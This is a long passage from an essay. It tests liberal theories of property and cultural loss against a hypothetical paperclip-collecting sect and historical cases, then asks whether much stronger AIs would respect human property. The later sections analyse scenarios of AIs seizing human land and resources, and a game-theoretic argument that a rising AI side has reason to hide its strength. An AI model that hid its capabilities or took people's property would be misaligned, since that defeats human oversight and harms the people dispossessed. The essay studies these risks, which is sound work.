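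The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that people come to own an unowned thing by mixing their labour with it. Nozick doubts that this tells us much about who owns what. He asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars owns the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. And if you pour your can of tomato juice into the sea, it seems more likely that you have lost the juice than gained the sea. But Nozick keeps Locke's condition, known as the Lockean proviso, that there be "enough and as good left in common for others".

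A strict reading of the proviso may rule out all permanent property. Suppose Z is the first person who finds too little left to take. Y, the last person to take something, left Z in that position, so Y's claim broke the proviso. But then X, who took something just before Y, left Y with nothing he could rightfully take, so X's claim broke it too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, back to the first.

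Nozick avoids this problem by separating two kinds of loss. When you fence a field, I may lose the chance to own it and also the use I was already making of it, such as grazing my sheep there. His weaker proviso forbids only takings that leave people worse off by ending a use they had, unless the taker compensates them. A man may not claim the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. Nor may he charge what he likes if he owned one of several and the rest dried up through no fault of his. Nozick holds that the man's property right never extended that far, so an emergency doesn't need to override it.

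Under this weaker rule, the sect could take nearly every galaxy, because no one would lose anything they now use. Under the strict rule, it would have to leave some galaxies for latecomers or compensate them for the lost opportunity.

But one of Nozick's examples suggests a position between the two. Someone finds a substance in an out-of-the-way place, discovers that it treats a disease, and takes the whole supply. At first he deprives nobody, because no one else would have found it. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that others would have, and Nozick thinks this might justify limiting his right to the substance, perhaps by restricting whether he can leave it to his heirs. He defends time limits on patents in the same way. He doesn't apply this reasoning to space, but it applies there too. If the sect reached a galaxy fifty years before anyone else could have, it brought the galaxy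 into use only fifty years sooner, and it is hard to see why that should entitle the sect to keep it for billions of years.

The proviso also needs a baseline, since "worse off" means worse off than in some other situation. Nozick admits that the baseline is hard to fix and leaves the question to others, though he says that his own is very low compared with what a society with private property produces. *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, objects that he must be comparing markets with a lawless state of nature, as Thomas Hobbes did to justify absolute government. Nearly any arrangement looks good beside that. The post argues that the right comparison is with the status quo, and that Nozick's case then fails because markets do leave some people worse off than they were.

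Carlsmith's sect passes even this test, at least for ordinary wealth. Its neighbours are far better off than when it appeared, and better off than if it had never existed. After 158 years they are 23 times richer, whereas they would be only about ten times richer if growth without the sect had been 1.5% a year. They do worse only in how much they own of things nobody can make more of, the largest example being galaxies.

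### Sales that affect people outside them

Fixed supply is also a problem for the premise about just transfers. The sect and the people who sell to it consent to their deals, but those deals also affect other people. Liberals can easily deal with some of these effects. If smoke from a paperclip foundry drifts into the house next door, the sect has crossed a boundary and must stop or pay compensation.

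Effects on prices are different. When the sect buys up steel, hospitals pay more for beds. Most economists wouldn't count this as a harm that needs correcting, because the steelmakers gain what the hospitals lose, and higher prices encourage them to make more steel. Nozick similarly denies that a trader wrongs a rival by entering his market and taking some of his customers. A society that treated every such loss as an injury would have to forbid competition. But higher prices don't produce more coastline, and people who keep losing to richer bidders may never get any.

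Hanson discusses this fear in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, using the example of a sea view. He points out that we have a reason to want our richer neighbours to be unlike us, because if they prefer mountains, their wealth does less to price us out of a sea view. A sect that wants paperclips should then be an easier neighbour than a rich sect with ordinary tastes.

That is true while the sect needs only a little metal. But paperclips require matter and energy, and a large enough demand for them would mean mining the sea cliffs. Agents who enjoy entirely different things may still compete for the resources to make them. Hanson also argues for calm on the grounds that people who save modestly now could support many descendants later, if their property stays secure. This works in Carlsmith's case, where the others keep their ample homes. It wouldn't have helped the horses that cars replaced, because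 they had no savings and, as Hanson observes, most could no longer earn enough to live on.

### Whether just steps stay just when they add up

Nozick wrote about Chamberlain partly with socialism in mind, and G. A. Cohen (1995) tried to defend socialism against him in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*. Cohen argued that the fans consent to watching basketball but not to everything that follows. A very rich Chamberlain may have power over them and over their children, who never bought a ticket. Nozick thought that third parties had no complaint, since they still had the shares they started with. Cohen replied that what you can do with your share depends on what other people hold. The numbers above illustrate his point, since people who have 23 times as much money can afford half as much land.

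Carlsmith specifies that everyone who deals with the sect is fully informed, but this doesn't answer Cohen, because being informed doesn't give anyone a reason to act differently. A woman choosing a fridge may know exactly where the sect's growth is leading, and hate it. If she buys a worse fridge from somebody else, the sect will still reach half in the same year. If everyone reasons as she does, together they could finance an outcome that each of them would have paid to avoid. They are free to organise a boycott, but anyone who stays out of it gets the better fridge.

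Nozick describes a buyer who makes secret bids to all the owners of a vital substance at once. Each owner sells because he assumes he can buy more from the others. No single sale breaks the proviso, but Nozick says the combination does. He concludes that if no one may claim all the drinkable water in the world, no one may buy it all either. So even on his theory, sales that are each acceptable can leave the buyer with a holding he may not use as he likes.

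He expects this almost never to happen, because the price of what remains rises as a buyer acquires more. Rising prices are a good defence against a buyer with a fixed budget, but a weaker one against a buyer whose budget grows faster than everyone else's for three centuries. Galaxies have no sellers, so rising prices do nothing to slow their settlement.

Cohen also claimed that a transfer can be free of injustice without making anyone an owner. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a rolling pin rolls downhill into the kitchen of a man who mistakes it for the one he lost. Nobody has done wrong, but the pin isn't his. The encyclopedia replies that Nozick never said the pin would be his, because he requires steps that pass on ownership, such as informed sales. The sect meets that requirement. The example better shows how little Nozick says about which steps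 count.

John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) Nozick was answering, worried that many separate agreements, each of them fair, can over generations destroy the conditions that made them fair, such as a rough equality of bargaining power and opportunity. No buyer or seller can foresee or prevent this alone, so Rawls thought institutions had to preserve what he called background justice, partly by breaking up large concentrations of wealth. He was especially concerned with the fair value of political liberties, meaning that people with similar ability and motivation should have roughly the same chance to influence government, whether they are rich or poor.

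Rawls put equal basic liberties first and the distribution of wealth second. Essential Scholars (2023) replies on Nozick's behalf that this division is arbitrary, because people express their values through what they buy as well as what they say. On this view, taking the sect's money is like censoring its members. The comparison has some force, since paperclips matter to them about as much as worship matters to others. But Rawls worries that one group's wealth could make everyone else's votes worth less, and he can believe that while still thinking property matters. Influence over a government is also in fixed supply, so if the sect's share grows from 1% to 90%, economic growth can't restore the influence that others lost.

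The sect's dominance is therefore easier to object to in politics than in the market, and Carlsmith admits in a footnote that one can wonder why the existing political order lets the sect win. But Rawls's principle limits only the power of money, and the sect's population is growing too. If its members become a majority of adults, they can win every election with one vote each, and the fair value of political liberties will then protect that majority too.

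Rawls also thought that nobody deserves their natural talents, and the sect's members did nothing to earn theirs. *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?*, an article in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, defends Nozick against this kind of objection and against the claim that Chamberlain owes society for using its infrastructure. Neither objection is very strong against the sect, because it has given society more than it took and Rawls allows inequalities that benefit the worst off as much as possible. He could still ask whether the sect's poorest neighbours might have done even better under another arrangement.

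Julian Sanchez (2011) notes that one could hold that justice entitles people to a share of what society produces over time, rather than to particular possessions. Each new child would then be owed a share, so no one-time division of property could satisfy everyone permanently. On this view, the Chamberlain argument starts from a false premise, because the fans never owned their 25 cents unconditionally. A child born outside the sect in year 158 would have a claim that her ancestors could not have sold. But the sect's children would have the same claim, and there are more of them.

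### The difference between a just result and a good one

Given these objections, the sect has a strong claim to its houses, factories and savings, but a much weaker one to all the galaxies or to permanent control of the government. Even a perfect claim to everything wouldn't make the outcome good. A man has the right to burn a painting he owns, but the rest of us may still think it terrible that he does.

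Carlsmith prefers joy, understanding, beauty and love, and regards the paperclip future as a catastrophic waste. But he compares the sect's success to one country beating another in a race to settle uninhabited land, rather than to one country invading the other. He recognises that colonists have used similar language, so it is essential that the land really is uninhabited.

How much the waste matters depends on whether more resources keep making the world better. If the others kept a hundredth of the twenty billion reachable galaxies, they would have two hundred million. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive, flourish and explore might think this is plenty. For a total utilitarian, who expects twice the resources to support twice as many happy lives, losing 99% of the galaxies means losing 99% of the value that was possible. Liberals don't have to choose between these views unless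 they want to say how bad the outcome is.

Carlsmith distinguishes three things we might do to promote our values. We can defend boundaries against people who attack them, which may justify violence. We can compete while those boundaries remain secure. Or we can become the aggressors ourselves. Since the sect attacks nobody, its neighbours can compete with it by working harder, saving more, raising more children, arguing with its members or trying to reach the galaxies first. But if they bombed its warehouses, they would be the aggressors. He warns that the more differences in values we accept as grounds for violence, the more we are asking for either constant fighting or everyone to want the same things.

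Under the fourth premise, only poor values by themselves are ruled out as a reason for force. A government could still act against the sect for buying all the water or for dominating elections with its money, but the government would have to apply the same rules to a sect that loved music. A cap on the fraction of unowned galaxies any group may claim, if adopted before anyone sets out, takes nothing from anybody, while taking galaxies from the sect after it has settled them would look much more like theft.

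Wei Dai, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, adds a reason to be cautious about giving up resources, though he is discussing whether people should deliberately give a share of the future to AIs with different values. Our descendants might study moral philosophy for millions of years and discover what is truly worth doing, only to find that they control a small part of the universe. People can give resources away later, but they may never get them back. Carlsmith agrees that this is important, but replies that a small team of programmers could use the same argument to keep power from the rest of humanity until the team had worked out what was right. Wei Dai answers that other people wouldn't trust such a team, and that small groups have a poor record of solving ethics by themselves. Both points are sensible, but they count against any group that wants to decide alone, including one that seized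 the galaxies to keep them from the sect.

### Whether paperclips are a fair example

Slimepriestess, who also commented on Carlsmith's essay, thinks paperclips make the case look worse than it would be, because they are an example of values that produce nothing worth having, which values we can't understand need not be. Mozart might have found modern electronic music incomprehensible and still recognised its maker as a fellow musician. Someone with no wish to collect stamps can find another person's collection beautiful. Hardly anybody admires paperclips, tyres or bank statements. But Slimepriestess imagines a sect in which each paperclip is unique and stands for some moment or idea in its owner's life, so that the living rooms full of boxes seem more like archives or shrines.

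This is a good objection to using the example as evidence about what unfamiliar agents would want. Carlsmith himself calls the goal of maximising paperclips an unfortunate cartoon. If the sect filled the galaxies with strange music, his verdict of catastrophic waste would be much less obvious, although a universe with only one kind of music would still lack a great deal. None of this affects the argument that nobody is wronged, because none of its premises is about how good the sect's tastes are.

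Slimepriestess goes further and predicts that alien pursuits would usually have some worth we could see, because novelty seems intrinsic to agency. This is less convincing. Human collectors get bored, show off to one another and argue about what is beautiful, which helps make their collections interesting. An agent could be very good at getting what it wants without doing any of this. If it wanted identical objects, it would use novelty to invent better factories, which would then make the same object for ever. The sect's neighbours in year 100 might be unable to tell which kind of agent they were living beside.

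## Peoples and ways of life that lost ground within the law

Languages, religions and peoples have often lost ground to more successful neighbours, and the law frequently favoured those neighbours. Liberals have never promised to prevent such losses. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, argued that genuine goods conflict, so a society that makes room for some of them leaves less room for others. John Rawls took up this idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993), writing that there is "no social world without loss". He thought that if a way of life can't survive among people who enjoy equal liberties, a democracy has no acceptable means of saving it.

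Suppose a government builds a road to a remote fishing village so that ambulances can reach it, as it would for any village. Twenty years later, most of the young people have moved to the city, and only the old speak the local dialect. The government wasn't trying to promote or discourage any way of life, so its aims were neutral, but its effects weren't, because the road did more for people who liked cities than for people who liked the village.

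Rawls thought a liberal state should be neutral in its aims but could not practicably be neutral in its effects. To cancel the effect of the road, for example, the government would have to pay young people to stay and keep raising the payment until enough of them did. If only aims count, a law that treats paperclips and hymns alike is neutral even if people eventually stop singing hymns. But a rule can apply to everybody and still burden one group far more than others, and the people who write the rules often stand to gain from the result.

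### The allotment of Native American land

In the 1880s, Native American tribes in the United States held much of their land in common. The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, let the government divide a reservation into individual holdings, typically 160 acres for the head of a family and less for other people. The owners could not sell for 25 years. The government declared the remaining land "surplus" and offered it to settlers. According to *1887*, an entry in the National Library of Medicine's timeline of Native history, the Act's purpose was to dissolve tribal lands and leadership and to assimilate Native families.

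Native Americans held 138 million acres in 1887. By 1934, when Congress ended allotment, they held 48 million, according to the FEMA training page *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, or 52 million, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. By either figure, they had lost more than three-fifths of their land. EBSCO attributes 60 million acres of the loss to the government declaring land surplus, and HowStuffWorks attributes another 27 million to later laws that let people sell their holdings before the 25-year trust period ended.

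Consent was often missing or doubtful. The Act required a tribe to agree before the government could sell its surplus land, but officials pressured tribes to accept. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress could dispose of tribal land without the consent that a treaty had promised. Some individual owners sold after intimidation or fraud. From 1906 the Secretary of the Interior could declare an owner "competent", which gave the owner full title and made the land taxable. HowStuffWorks reports that this often happened without the owner's knowledge, and the owner then lost the land for unpaid tax. The government often forced owners who kept their land to lease it to others, according to the encyclopedia entry *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*.

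The 27 million acres include willing sales, swindles and tax forfeitures, and the total doesn't separate them. But even if all of that land had been sold honestly, less than a third of the loss would have been consensual. Lawful displacement requires consent as well as legality, because a group that controls the legislature can make its own actions legal. Allotment didn't meet the consent requirement, so it wasn't lawful displacement.

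Dividing the land would have put the tribes at risk even if every buyer had been honest. When a tribe owns a valley in common, its members decide together whether to sell. If the valley is divided among eighty families, each can sell alone, and a family in debt may have little choice. Each sale leaves the others with less shared grazing and fewer neighbours who speak their language, so the next family has less reason to stay. The tribe can lose the valley even if most of its members wanted to keep it.

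### Quebec's language law

French speakers in Quebec faced a milder version of this problem. They were a majority in their province but a small minority in North America. Many of the best jobs were in English, and by the 1970s most immigrants to Quebec were sending their children to English schools. This made sense for each family, but if it continued, French would gradually stop being the main language of Montreal.

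In 1977 Quebec adopted the Charter of the French Language, also known as Bill 101. It made French the normal language of government, work and commerce, and required children in publicly funded schools to study in French. The main exception was for children whose parents had gone to school in English. The original Charter also banned other languages from most commercial signs. Canada's Supreme Court held in 1988 that Quebec could require French on signs, and even require it to be the most prominent language, but had not justified excluding other languages. Quebec kept the ban on outdoor signs until 1993 by invoking a constitutional clause that lets legislatures override certain rights. It then allowed other languages on those signs as long as French was predominant.

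The school rule largely achieved its purpose, since the great majority of immigrants' children now study in French. Even so, the share of Quebecers who spoke mainly French at home fell from 79% in Canada's 2016 census to 77.5% in 2021.

The rule also restricts French speakers. In 2005 the Supreme Court refused a group of mostly French-speaking parents access to publicly funded English schools. An English-speaking family on the same street could choose either system. Richer parents can avoid the rule by paying for a private school that takes no subsidy, so it mainly restricts people who can't afford one.

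### The Amish and the Haredim

Some groups that keep their distance from liberal culture are growing. The Amish are Christians who live apart from modern society, travel by horse and buggy, and mostly leave school at about fourteen. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts their number in North America at 421,200, an increase of 32% since 2017. Few outsiders join. The population grows because families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults.

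The college says that the Amish population doubles about every twenty years. At that pace, there would be more than 13 million Amish in a century. At the past year's growth rate of about 2.5%, there would be about five million. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, but the gap between them shows how much small differences in the growth rate change the projected population.

American courts have accommodated the Amish to some extent. *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned three parents who refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to high school, although the state required attendance until 16. A county court fined them five dollars each. An expert witness testified that compulsory high school could destroy the Old Order Amish community. Wisconsin pointed out that its law applied to everyone and had a secular purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a rule that is neutral on its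 face can still violate the state's duty of neutrality if it unduly burdens religion.

So the Court considered the law's effects as well as its aims, but it granted only a narrow exemption, covering one or two years of school after the eighth grade. The Amish had to show three centuries of consistent practice and a record of supporting themselves, which the Court thought few other groups could match. Someone who rejected modern values for philosophical reasons, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would not have qualified. Justice White wrote that the case would have been very different for him if the Amish had refused all schooling. In 1990 the Court narrowed the principle further, holding that the Constitution doesn't ordinarily require religious exemptions from neutral, generally applicable laws, but it did not overrule *Yoder*.

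The Haredim, Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, live in communities that follow rabbinic authority and honour men who devote themselves to religious study. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, count about 1.45 million Haredim, or 14.3% of the population, growing by around 4.2% a year. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, identify Haredim differently and count 1.31 million, or 12.9%, growing by 3.45% a year. A population growing at 4.2% a year is 5.2 times as large after forty years, compared with 3.9 times at 3.45%.

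Israel's official statisticians expect Haredim to make up 24.4% of the population by 2050, while the Israel Democracy Institute's *Haredim in Israel 2050* puts the share at about 22%. For 2065 the official projection is 32%, but Regev and Miletzky reject it and expect between 18% and 23%, depending on how far birth rates fall.

Unlike the paperclip sect, Haredim have grown without outearning their neighbours. Only 54% of Haredi men have jobs, and Haredi employees earn on average 56% of what other Jewish employees earn. But election results depend on how many people vote for a party, not on their income, and in Cahaner and Malach's figures the two main Haredi parties' share of the vote rose from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022.

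As the Haredim have grown in number, accommodating them has also become a greater burden on other Israelis. *The Socioeconomic Conduct of the Ultra-Orthodox Sector* reports that the government exempted a limited number of religious students from military service when Israel was founded, and removed the limit in 1977. Haredim are now 23.5% of those due for military service, and the Israel Democracy Institute expects them to be 40% by 2050. Exempting a few students hardly affects anyone else, but if two-fifths of those due for service each year were exempt, the rest would have to serve much longer.

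Eli Paley, who founded the institute that published Regev and Miletzky's report, objects in its foreword to the use of such data to portray an entire population as a threat. His warning is reasonable, and the argument about conscription doesn't depend on that portrayal. An Israeli can admire religious study and still think the exemption is unfair, and would have the same complaint if two-fifths of the recruits were exempted for a secular pursuit.

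### Protecting a group and restricting its members

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka proposed a test for measures like these in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). An external protection shields a group from decisions made by outsiders, who may be richer or more numerous. An internal restriction limits the freedom of the group's own members to keep its customs intact. Kymlicka thinks liberals can support many external protections and should generally oppose internal restrictions. The tutor2u study notes summarise external protections as good group rights and internal restrictions as bad ones.

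Kymlicka defends external protections on grounds of equality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that people's self-respect is connected to the respect their cultural group receives, and that giving up one's own culture is very hard. Members of the majority rarely have to consider giving up theirs, because the schools, courts and shops around them already use their language. He thinks minorities are entitled to some help because they may have to fight for what the majority gets automatically.

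A rule against selling reservation land to outsiders is an external protection, since it stops richer buyers from acquiring it one family at a time. But it also makes the land hard to mortgage, so a woman who owns some may struggle to borrow money to start a business. Kymlicka regards this as a real drawback, though one that doesn't take away anybody's basic civil or political liberties.

Quebec's language law also does both. Its rules on signs and workplaces restrain companies that might otherwise operate only in English, while its rule on schools restrains French-speaking parents in order to protect a language that they may be happy for their own children to use less. A defender can say that each family benefits when others keep using French, much as each telephone user benefits when others are on the network. That is a good argument for some kind of collective rule, but a parent who doesn't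 value the benefit is still restricted by it.

The exemption in *Yoder* protected Amish parents from the state, but it may have restricted their children. Justice Douglas, who dissented in part, thought a child who wanted to attend high school should be able to go, even if the parents objected. The majority replied that nobody had raised the issue. The only child to testify, Frieda Yoder, had said her own beliefs guided her decision. Wisconsin also argued that children who later left the Amish would be ill-equipped for life outside. The Court called this highly speculative because it had no specific evidence that members were leaving. If 85% of Amish children now join the church, about one in seven does not.

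Haredi boys have a similar difficulty. Cahaner and Malach report that 16% of them take at least one school-leaving exam, compared with 77% of Haredi girls. A young man who decides at twenty to become an engineer has years of mathematics to catch up on. Rawls required only that children in such communities learn their constitutional rights, including that leaving their religion is no crime. This would tell the young man that he may leave, but do little to help him earn a living afterwards.

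So Kymlicka's distinction is more useful for classifying a rule's effects than for classifying rules. Some of these groups also don't fit easily into his theory. Callan (2016), in *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism*, says that the later version of the theory solved some problems but created others. Under that version, minorities have rights either to govern themselves as nations or to integrate as immigrants. French-speaking Quebec is plainly a national minority, but the Amish do not seek a state of their own and have resisted integration for three centuries.

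### Whether protection freezes cultures

Other critics doubt that anyone should protect cultures at all. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that cultures live by changing and borrowing from one another. Anyone who tries to preserve one has to pick a version of it, often one that some of its members were already abandoning. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to treating cultures like endangered species. In his view, a culture survives only if each new generation is persuaded to take it up, and members who have no chance to refuse haven't been persuaded.

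Kymlicka replies that a culture can continue to exist while its character changes. During the Quiet Revolution of the 1960s, French-speaking Quebecers took control of schools and hospitals from the Catholic Church and abandoned many of their grandparents' customs, but they remained a French-speaking society. A law that protects the language still leaves people free to reject religion in what they write.

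This reply is strong for Quebec but weaker for the Amish, because people can express nearly any opinion in a given language, whereas Amish life consists largely of particular rules about work, dress and technology. If members dropped most of these rules, little distinctively Amish would remain. The best protection for such a community may be to leave its rules alone and ensure that anyone who wants to go has the schooling and money to do so. Its elders might fear that more members would then go, and they could be right, but acting on that fear would mean relying on members' poverty to stop them leaving.

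### Competitors who differ more than human groups do

Children born into Amish and Haredi communities sometimes want a different life. Regev and Miletzky estimate that 13.5% of young Haredim leave the community. Without net departures, it would grow by 3.85% a year instead of 3.45%, and after forty years it would be 4.5 times its present size instead of 3.9 times. People also want things besides growth. Haredi women had 7.5 children on average in 2003–2005 and 6.5 in 2021–2023, and Regev and Miletzky connect this decline to the cost of living and women's careers. Neither departures nor competing desires would slow the growth of a competitor that wanted only to multiply and whose offspring all wanted the same.

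Human losers can also usually join the winners. A fisherman's daughter can move to the city and train as a nurse, and a French speaker in Montreal can learn English. Liberals accept the death of a dialect partly because its speakers' grandchildren can do well in another language. That would be less reassuring if the winners' advantage came from abilities that nobody else could acquire. Rawls was writing about a society that loses some ways of life while its people continue with others, and he wasn't considering a competitor who might leave all of those people with a tiny share, however they lived.

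Among these cases, allotment had the widest gap in power, and the stronger side broke its promises when they kept it from taking the land. The settlers wanted that land for much the same reasons as the people already living there, to grow food and raise families. A competitor with stranger aims might have no use for farmland, or it might want the minerals under every field.

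## Whether the strong would go on respecting the weak

Carlsmith asks readers to assume that his paperclip sect keeps obeying the law after it has won. Native American tribes had actual treaties, but these failed to protect them. The weak need a reason to expect good treatment from someone much stronger, and Hanson offers the most hopeful one. He thinks the strong will want law for their own purposes, and that the weak can rely on the same law.

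### Hanson's argument from law

While robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson wants them to be peaceful and as productive as possible, since both sides gain from trade. Once they are vastly more capable, he thinks people will have little work to sell and will be like retirees who have moved abroad. A British pensioner in Spain needs her neighbours to leave her savings alone and sell her groceries, even if they don't share her taste in music. Hanson expects the robots' world to be so rich that people's savings would buy them a comfortable, if not central, place in it.

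For the strong to go on respecting the weak, creatures who don't share values must be able to live in peace. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson suggests that people inherited their fear of strangers from ancestors who could keep the peace only with people they knew. Trade, contracts, law and treaties have since let us live with foreigners who look and act differently. These require each side to understand what the other says and roughly predict its behavior, but not to share its values. The history of trade is good evidence that such peace is possible.

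Hanson finds two other fears more reasonable. The first is that richer neighbours will outbid us. He answers that people can save now, but this assumes that nobody takes the savings, so the second fear, of war and theft, is more serious. He replies that people have greatly reduced both over the past few centuries, mainly by getting better at making commitments and monitoring one another's actions, and hardly at all by growing fonder of distant foreigners. He admits that the trend may not continue, but thinks the mere possibility of being robbed later is a poor reason to exterminate someone now.

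Hanson's last premise is that robots will apply the same law to us as to each other. If robots had separate courts for us, they could abolish those courts without losing anything. If we shared courts, a ruling that let a robot take a person's house might make other robots worry about their own houses. He therefore recommends that people and robots live among each other, under institutions that make as few formal distinctions between them as possible. A robot that wanted to cancel human-owned shares would then have to start with the shareholders of companies it did business with.

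### Rules that outsiders can check

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, agreed with Hanson that law deserved more attention than values, but thought he had been unfair to the people who wanted AIs to share human values. Two diners who both love lobster share a value in one sense, but each wants to eat the lobster. People who hope for AIs with the right values instead mean AIs that want us to have what we enjoy. Grace pointed out that this would be better than any amount of trade, because buying from the world economy is pleasant but much less so than having a world economy devoted to pleasing you.

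It is hard to tell whether you have such an AI. A utilitarian may push you in front of a train for the greater good or out of spite, and to know which, you would have to repeat all his calculations with facts you had to take from him. It is much easier to check whether he kept a promise not to push anyone. Grace thought we already treat organisations this way. Courts can find out whether a company gave its staff toilet breaks, but could hardly establish whether its policy on breaks was the best one by some agreed set of values. Even if programmers could verify the values of an AI they had built, everyone else would have to trust the programmers.

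Grace limited her argument to a world in which AI improves in steps and no single agent becomes stronger than the rest of society for a long time. If the first powerful AI quickly controlled everything, she thought its values might matter most. This limit matters because a rule that is easy to check is useful only to someone who can respond when it is broken. The pensioner may be able to prove that the bank emptied her account, but she still needs a court that will make the bank pay.

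### What makes a bargain worth keeping

Game theorists have a simple model of when a self-interested agent will keep a bargain that no court enforces. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or cheat. The stronger player gets R when both cooperate, T when it cheats a partner who is cooperating, and P when both cheat, where T > R > P. Suppose the weaker player never cooperates again after being cheated once.

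Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the stronger player gives to the next round compared with this one. The weight is low if the player is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon. Cooperating for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating now brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

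R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. The stronger player will cooperate even if it cares only half as much about each round as about the one before. If the weaker player can barely punish, so that the stronger one still gets 2.9 a round after cooperation ends, the threshold rises to 2/2.1, or about 0.95. Even a perfectly patient player would then cheat if it thought the relationship had more than about a one-in-twenty chance of ending each round anyway. If P reaches 3, the stronger player loses nothing by cheating, however much it cares about the future.

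A larger prize also makes cheating more attractive. If the weaker player owns something valuable and T is 20, the threshold with weak punishment is above 0.99. Smaller stakes lower the threshold. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect people and AIs with different goals to be strategic competitors by default. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that the two sides can make many small trades that benefit both. If cheating on one small trade raises the stronger player's payoff only from 3 to 3.1, the threshold falls back to 0.5 even with weak punishment. But keeping trades small doesn't protect the land and power stations people own, which a strong partner could seize all at once.

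The philosopher David Hume imagined an extreme case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), in which rational creatures live among us but are too weak to resist us or ever make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing that we were bound to leave to them. Hume believed that rules of property exist because they are useful to those who keep them, and these creatures could never make it useful for us to respect their belongings. He added that Europeans had been tempted to imagine that they were in this position with the people they called Indians, and had thrown off justice and even humanity in dealing with them.

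Hume's creatures were always weak. If one side is growing stronger, the danger may begin much earlier, for a reason the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose people and AIs are dividing something worth 100 this decade and another 100 the next. If they fight now, people have a 70% chance of winning everything for both decades, and each side loses 10 in the fighting, so war is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to the people. If they wait, the people's chance of winning the next decade's 100 falls to 10%.

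Even if the AIs offered people all 100 this decade to keep the peace, by the next decade the AIs could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war and would accept no less, which leaves people at most 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to people, and they do better by attacking at once. Both sides would prefer an agreement that gave people 70 in each decade. People would get 140 in total and the AIs 60, compared with the 50 the AIs could expect from an early war. But the AIs can't bind their future selves to honour the second half of the agreement. Fearon called this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war between two sides that understand each other perfectly. The rising side therefore has reason to fear an early attack and to hide its strength.

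### Whether the strong would endanger themselves

The model above has only two players, whereas Hanson expects many strong agents who trade mostly with one another. Suppose a strong agent earns 3 a round from dealing with the weak and 100 from dealing with its equals. If it robs the weak, it gets 5 from them once and 2.9 a round afterwards. Suppose the robbery also makes its equals slightly more cautious, so its trade with them falls from 100 to 99. T is now 105, R is 103 and P is 101.9, so the threshold is 2/3.1, or about 0.65 instead of 0.95. After the robbery, the strong agent loses 1 a round in trade with its equals but only 0.1 in its dealings with the weak, so even slight caution among the strong protects the weak far more than the weak can protect themselves.

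*The case for AI property rights*, an essay by Guive Assadi (last edited January 2026), develops this argument using Alaska as an example. Alaska has about a trillion dollars' worth of property, not counting what the federal government owns. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would easily win any civil war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because nobody else's property would be safe afterwards, and people who fear confiscation stop working and investing. In an AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host summarized Assadi's view that property is a stable and extremely useful way to coordinate, and that very smart AIs would want it too.

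Assadi sees property as a focal point, a rule that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. The protection it gives the weak doesn't depend on affection, shared values or their having anything to sell. He thinks it would cover people who did no work and lived on their investments, because robbing them would still show every AI that property could be taken. He compares them to a man who sells ice cream on a beach and doesn't worry that Amazon will take his van, though Amazon is far better organised than he is.

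Assadi says the argument fails if the strong can switch to a different rule with little loss. A single AI that had become stronger than everyone else would have no equals to alarm. He thinks this is unlikely, and puts the chance of runaway self-improvement in AI software at 5–10%. AIs that were much better than people at making agreements might also recognise property only among agents with that skill, or only among AIs. If they could do either without alarming each other, the 1% loss in the example would disappear and the threshold would return to 0.95.

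American history shows how easily the strong can take from the weak while respecting one another's property. Assadi argues that removing the Cherokees from their land did the United States considerable harm, because other tribes stopped trusting its offers and the wars with them grew worse. That may be true, but settlers still trusted one another's title deeds. Native Americans later lost well over half of their remaining land under the allotment policy, yet confidence in American property didn't generally collapse, since white owners could see that the government wasn't coming for their land. Assadi himself regards the British colonisation of Tasmania as the clearest case in which the stronger side benefited from taking everything. He concludes that AIs are most likely to rob us if a sharply separate AI society suddenly meets ours, and least likely if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside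 mixed organisations.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay on "othering" gives a further reason to hope that the dividing line won't fall between AIs and people. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they banded together, but they have never tried because they don't see themselves as a group with common interests. AIs may be equally divided. Another reader answers that humans could fare about as badly even if AIs don't form a single coalition. In a war between two AI alliances, for example, each could take human land to stop the other from getting it first.

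People also have something to bargain with at the start. *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, points out that people own the computers, factories and power contracts that the first highly capable AIs will need. It argues that an AI that left to build its own civilisation in the desert would fall behind those that stayed and rented a car factory, as long as human law was not too burdensome. This is a good argument about the early years, but it weakens as AIs build their own factories.

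### Building an enforcer together

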